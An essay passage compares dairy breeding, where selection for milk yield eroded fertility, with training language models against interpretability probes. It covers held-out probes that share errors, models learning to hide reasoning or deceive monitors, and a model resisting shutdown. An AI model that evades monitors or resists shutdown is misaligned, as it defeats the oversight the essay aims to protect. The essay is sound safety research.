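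Smaller experiments are less consistent. In a Jersey experiment tabulated by Rauw and colleagues, the selected cows gave 1,066 kg more milk in their first lactation and took 11 days longer to conceive. But farmers had also first inseminated them 11 days later, a date that depends partly on the farmer. In a Holstein experiment with a yield gap of more than 2,200 kg, the trend in days to conception did not differ significantly between the lines.

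*Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* also reports a correlation of −0.27 across the genome between markers' estimated effects on milk yield and on daughter pregnancy rate. The study concludes that some harmful fertility variants spread because they lay near variants that selection favoured. In selected regions with known fertility genes the correlation was −0.30, compared with −0.21 in selected regions without them. However, the selected regions as a whole had the same correlation as the entire genome, so these correlations are fairly weak evidence for that explanation.

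In principle, breeders could have protected fertility while giving up little milk yield. A breeder who knew both breeding values exactly could hold fertility constant and still get √(1 − r_g²) of the maximum gain in milk yield, which is 92% when the genetic correlation r_g is 0.4. But breeders lacked the information to do this. Fertility has a heritability of 0.04, so a cow's own record predicts her breeding value for it with an accuracy of only 0.2. A bull needs about 100 daughters with fertility records to reach an accuracy of 0.7, but only about 13 with milk records.

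The United States introduced a national evaluation of daughter pregnancy rate in 2003 and added conception rates in 2010, according to *Genome-wide association and genomic prediction for a reproductive index*. Fertility has since partly recovered. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* reports that daughter pregnancy rate has risen since 2000, and credits the shift towards selecting for health and reproduction. Actual pregnancy rates rose faster than the genetic values, so better management, including timed insemination, also contributed. The rise seems to have begun before the national evaluation, so the evaluation can't explain all of it.

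Genetic differences in fertility are still large enough to matter. In herds where all cows were managed alike, first-calf cows in the top quarter for genomic daughter pregnancy rate conceived after 165 days on average, compared with 195 days for those in the bottom quarter.

Daughter pregnancy rate is itself a proxy. *Targeted use of automated estrus detection and strategies to improve fertility outcomes* notes that a cow can score well by ovulating sooner after calving, by needing fewer inseminations, or by showing stronger sexual behaviour, which makes farmers more likely to notice that she is ready. Once breeders select on the rate, they need another measure to tell which of these they are getting. Similarly, a developer who adds a held-out probe to the reward may improve the behaviour but can no longer use that probe as an independent check.

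### Correlations that change under selection

Misztal and Lourenco (2024), in *Potential negative effects of genomic selection*, conclude that genomic selection can speed the decline of fitness traits with few or no records, while widely recorded ones can improve. They wrote after unofficial reports of more frequent problems in secondary traits. Those reports are a reason to investigate, but they give little evidence of how common the problems are.

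The genetic correlation can also change. *Estimation of heritabilities and genetic correlations by time slices using predictivity* (Misztal and Gowane, 2025) cites a commercial pig population in which, over a few years of genomic selection, the heritability of growth halved and its correlation with a fitness trait became 50% more unfavourable. If everything else in the formula stayed the same, the damage to fitness per generation would be about the same as before (0.71 × 1.5 = 1.06), but the gain in growth would be at least 29% smaller. In a broiler study summarised by the American Society of Animal Science (ASAS, 2024), heritabilities fell and marker effects shifted, but the correlations between traits did not change much.

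Correlations sometimes change sign, as Misztal and Gowane describe for thinness and productive life in Holsteins. When cows gave less milk, fat cows were those that turned feed into fat instead of milk, and thin cows lasted longer in the herd. At higher yields, cows needed fat reserves to get through lactation, so thinness became a disadvantage. A breeder who had checked the correlation only once, early on, would have continued to favour thin cows.

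Misztal and Gowane therefore propose re-estimating the correlation in each new generation. The breeder predicts trait X for the latest animals from the records of earlier generations, then compares the predictions with the latest animals' own measurements of Y:

r_g = corr(measured Y, predicted X) / (h_Y · accuracy of predicted X)

In simulations where they made the correlation fall by about 0.1 per generation, this estimate stayed within 0.05 of the true value. When they instead predicted fitness and measured production, the error reached 0.15, because the fitness predictions came from earlier generations and lagged behind the change. Gowane, Hidalgo and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic parameters via predictivity in large populations under strong genomic selection*, extended the test to ten generations with similar success. They too built the worsening correlation into their simulation, so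 their results show that breeders could detect such a change, but not that selection normally causes one.

### Being held out is not enough

The covariance formula for model training applies to every property of the outputs, including the score of a held-out probe. As pressure on the trained probe increases, the average held-out score changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the trained probe's score. The two scores may covary because both track honesty or because both contain the same errors.

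Suppose the trained probe's score has a variance of 1, of which 0.5 comes from honesty and 0.5 from error. One held-out probe has errors independent of the trained probe's. A second shares 0.3 of its error variance with the trained probe. Before training, both held-out probes have a correlation of 0.71 with honesty, so they look equally good. Suppose training then rewards the trained probe's score with a weight of 1 and dishonesty with a weight of 1.2. If all these variables are jointly normal, each one's average moves by its covariance with the total reward.

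| Quantity | Change in average |
|---|---|
| Trained probe | +0.4 |
| Honesty | −0.1 |
| Held-out probe, independent errors | −0.1 |
| Held-out probe, shared errors | +0.2 |

The held-out probe that shares the trained probe's errors shows an improvement even though the model has become less honest. A developer who relied on this probe would be worse informed than a developer with no held-out probe, because it seems to confirm the trained probe's result.

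Probes can share errors when developers fit them to the same labels, the same kind of text, or activations from the same layer. In Wehner and Fritz's toxicity experiments, the training probes and the held-out probes both learned from one text classifier's labels, so agreement between them after training could not have revealed a mistake in that classifier.

### Measuring whether two signals fail together

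The developer needs labelled outputs and should compare the two probes separately on honest and dishonest ones. The plain correlation between the probes is the wrong measure because two perfect probes would correlate perfectly. Suppose each probe misses 10% of lies. If their errors are independent, both will miss 1% of lies. If both miss the same 6% of lies, the held-out probe misses 60% of the lies that the trained probe misses. With 1,000 labelled lies, the trained probe would miss about 100, so the standard error of that 60% would be about 5 percentage points.

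This comparison covers only the mistakes that probes make on ordinary outputs, and training may produce outputs that cause others. An easy next step is to sample many answers to each prompt, keep those with the best scores on the trained probe, and label them. If the held-out probe also scores the dishonest answers among them as honest, it probably shares the errors that training will exploit.

A stronger test is to train a disposable copy of the model with one probe in the reward until that probe fails. At each checkpoint, the developer would label new outputs and measure the error rates of both the trained probe and the held-out one, much as Misztal and Gowane re-estimate a correlation in each generation. If the held-out probe starts to miss lies at the same point as the trained one, the held-out probe is a poor safeguard. A second copy, trained the same way but with no probe in the reward,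 would show how much the held-out probe deteriorates anyway. The developer would need to repeat the test several times, because the model may learn a different way to evade the probe in each run.

Another control would be to keep the original model. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes that a company that trains on interpretability should publish and evaluate the version from before that training. It argues that alternating ordinary training with penalties for detected misbehaviour works like natural selection, since each round removes the bad behaviours that the tools catch and leaves the ones they miss. The old version would serve as a baseline, like the unselected Holsteins, but evaluating only that version could not reveal a problem that arose later.

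Developers can also put pressure on a held-out measure without training on it directly. If a developer tries 16 training recipes and keeps the one with the best held-out score, any kind of misleading result becomes up to 16 times as likely. That is much less pressure than thousands of training steps, but it builds up if the developer keeps reusing the same measure. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* concerns accidental training that affected a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. It warns that developers can accidentally put pressure on many properties they meant to hold out, and then trust evaluations that are no longer reliable. Developers therefore have to check that a measure stayed out of training.

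### Should internals stay out of training altogether?

In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Mowshowitz (2025) argues that developers should never train a model on what interpretability tools find. They should train only on the model's final output and use the tools to study how the model produced it. Otherwise, he argues, the model learns to hide its reasoning from the tools, and they stop working when developers need them most.

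One commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* gives a good reason to treat internals differently from behaviour. A model trained on its behaviour may learn only to behave well when someone is watching, but the developer can still check its written reasoning and then its activations. If the developer has already trained on the activations and they look fine, there may be no deeper evidence left to check.

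In the essay, Nanda objects that all training optimizes some proxy for what the developer wants. He sees no fundamental reason to accept this for behaviour but forbid it for internals, and thinks whether training on internals is acceptable depends on facts that nobody has yet established. He also doubts that interpretability is good enough to serve as a test. If no lie detector is trustworthy, a ban protects a test that may never be useful, and gives up a way to train for things that are hard to see in outputs, such as whether a model acted for the right reasons.

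Nanda expects the harm to vary with the target, and guesses that training on internals to improve a model's coding style would damage safety audits less than training on them to prevent deception. In breeding terms, his guess is that coding style has a low genetic correlation with the readings used in audits. That is plausible, but a developer would have to measure the correlation, because two readings with unrelated names can still depend on the same features.

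The discussion under the essay includes a precedent for training on probes. Developers have long trained language models using reward models, which are practically probes because they score an answer with a linear layer on top of a network's final activations. This doesn't seem to have harmed interpretability. But a reward model usually uses a separate network's activations, so the precedent supports running a probe on a frozen copy, as Goodfire did, more than running one on the model being trained.

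Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* argues for guiding what a model learns without "fighting backprop", which means blocking something that the training data still reward. Its example is a model that learns both maths and pirate-speak from maths solutions written in pirate-speak. Goodfire breaks each update into the features it would strengthen, and wants to keep the maths and discard the rest. Simply removing the pirate directions from the update fails because pirate-speak still helps the model predict the text, so the model learns it another way. Goodfire reports that other methods avoid this problem, and that training has not bypassed them in its experiments so far. Apart from the work on false claims, the essay gives few results for judging these methods.

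Goodfire suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another, so that the tests remain an independent check. The training tools must use little compute because they run constantly. The testing tools can be slower and use more compute. One example is an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Goodfire concedes that the field's most successful interpretability tools so far share an assumption about how models represent information, which limits how different the two sets can be. If training moved information into a form that violates this assumption, every tool that depends on it could miss the information at once.

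Byrnes (2026, *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*) agrees with Mowshowitz about language models but describes a design that might avoid the most direct failure. He thinks the human brain stores beliefs and desires separately. A reward can depend on a reading of a person's beliefs, such as the belief that a friend is suffering, but it updates only that person's desires. It therefore creates no direct pressure to change the beliefs so that the reading becomes false.

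Byrnes later added that this protection is incomplete. If the system happens to find a deceptive plan that doesn't set off the alarm, the reward will still reinforce it. Applying the idea to a language model would require finding, or creating, separate weights for its desires. One commenter suggests using the reward to update only those weights, but notes that they may not exist.

Some people reject any general rule and would decide case by case, according to how easily the model could disguise the feature. For example, a model may learn to avoid being shut down because staying on helps it achieve almost any goal. Ordinary training then keeps rewarding that tendency, and a simple probe would probably stop detecting it. It should be much safer to train away a bad habit that brings the model little reward and that the developer catches early, through features the model can't do without. This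 fits the experiments, in which probes did better when the wanted behaviour was easy to learn. However, the approach is hard to apply because nobody has a reliable way to measure beforehand how well a model could disguise a feature.

Under a related position, a developer may train on any measure, including measures of the model's internals, as long as they keep some uncorrelated measures out of training and use them for validation. This preserves most of what Mowshowitz wants to protect without banning the research Nanda wants. It depends heavily on the held-out measures being uncorrelated with the trained one, so the developer needs evidence that they miss different problems and keep working when the trained one fails.

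### What the disagreement depends on

If there are many independent signals, using one up costs little. But the number of probes can greatly overstate the number of independent signals. If n probes are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces error only as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent probes would. Ten probes with an error correlation of 0.1 are worth about five independent ones. With a correlation of 0.6 they are worth 1.6, and no number of further probes would raise that above 1.7. A developer in that position who trains on one probe has put pressure on most of the evidence the other nine provide. Nanda expects the tools to differ considerably, so that non-linear probes or activation oracles might survive when linear probes fail. Mowshowitz's rule makes more sense if they mostly fail together.

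The availability of ground truth matters even more. Dairy farmers eventually learn whether a cow is pregnant, whatever her markers predict, and a developer can run a program to see whether it works. With such a check, losing a probe is tolerable because the developer can detect the damage and fit another. Nobody has an equally direct check on whether a model is honest about its intentions. Without labels, the developer also can't measure whether two probes share errors, so both may be wrong even when they agree. The argument for keeping some internals out of training is therefore strongest for behaviours that developers can't verify in any other way.

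People also disagree about who should have to show that training did no harm. The commenter who defended a held-out detector expects AI companies to adopt any useful method unless someone has already shown that it teaches models to hide things, and calls this burden of proof "completely unreasonable and inverted". Someone who appears to be Nanda replied that outside researchers could easily test for such hiding, and that critics would also need to show either that the method had failed to change the behaviour or that the tools it broke were useful. But outside tests require access to the trained model or a good imitation of it, which companies may not provide.

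In dairy breeding, the burden of proof effectively fell on those who worried about fertility, and there was no national genetic evaluation of fertility until it had been declining for almost 40 years. Misztal and Gowane warn that reversing such a decline can take a long time because fitness traits have low heritability. A developer can recover much faster by returning to a saved checkpoint, so experiments on training with internals are less risky than selection in a national herd. But the developer has to notice the problem first, so it seems reasonable to ask developers who train on internals to show beforehand which held-out measure would detect a failure.
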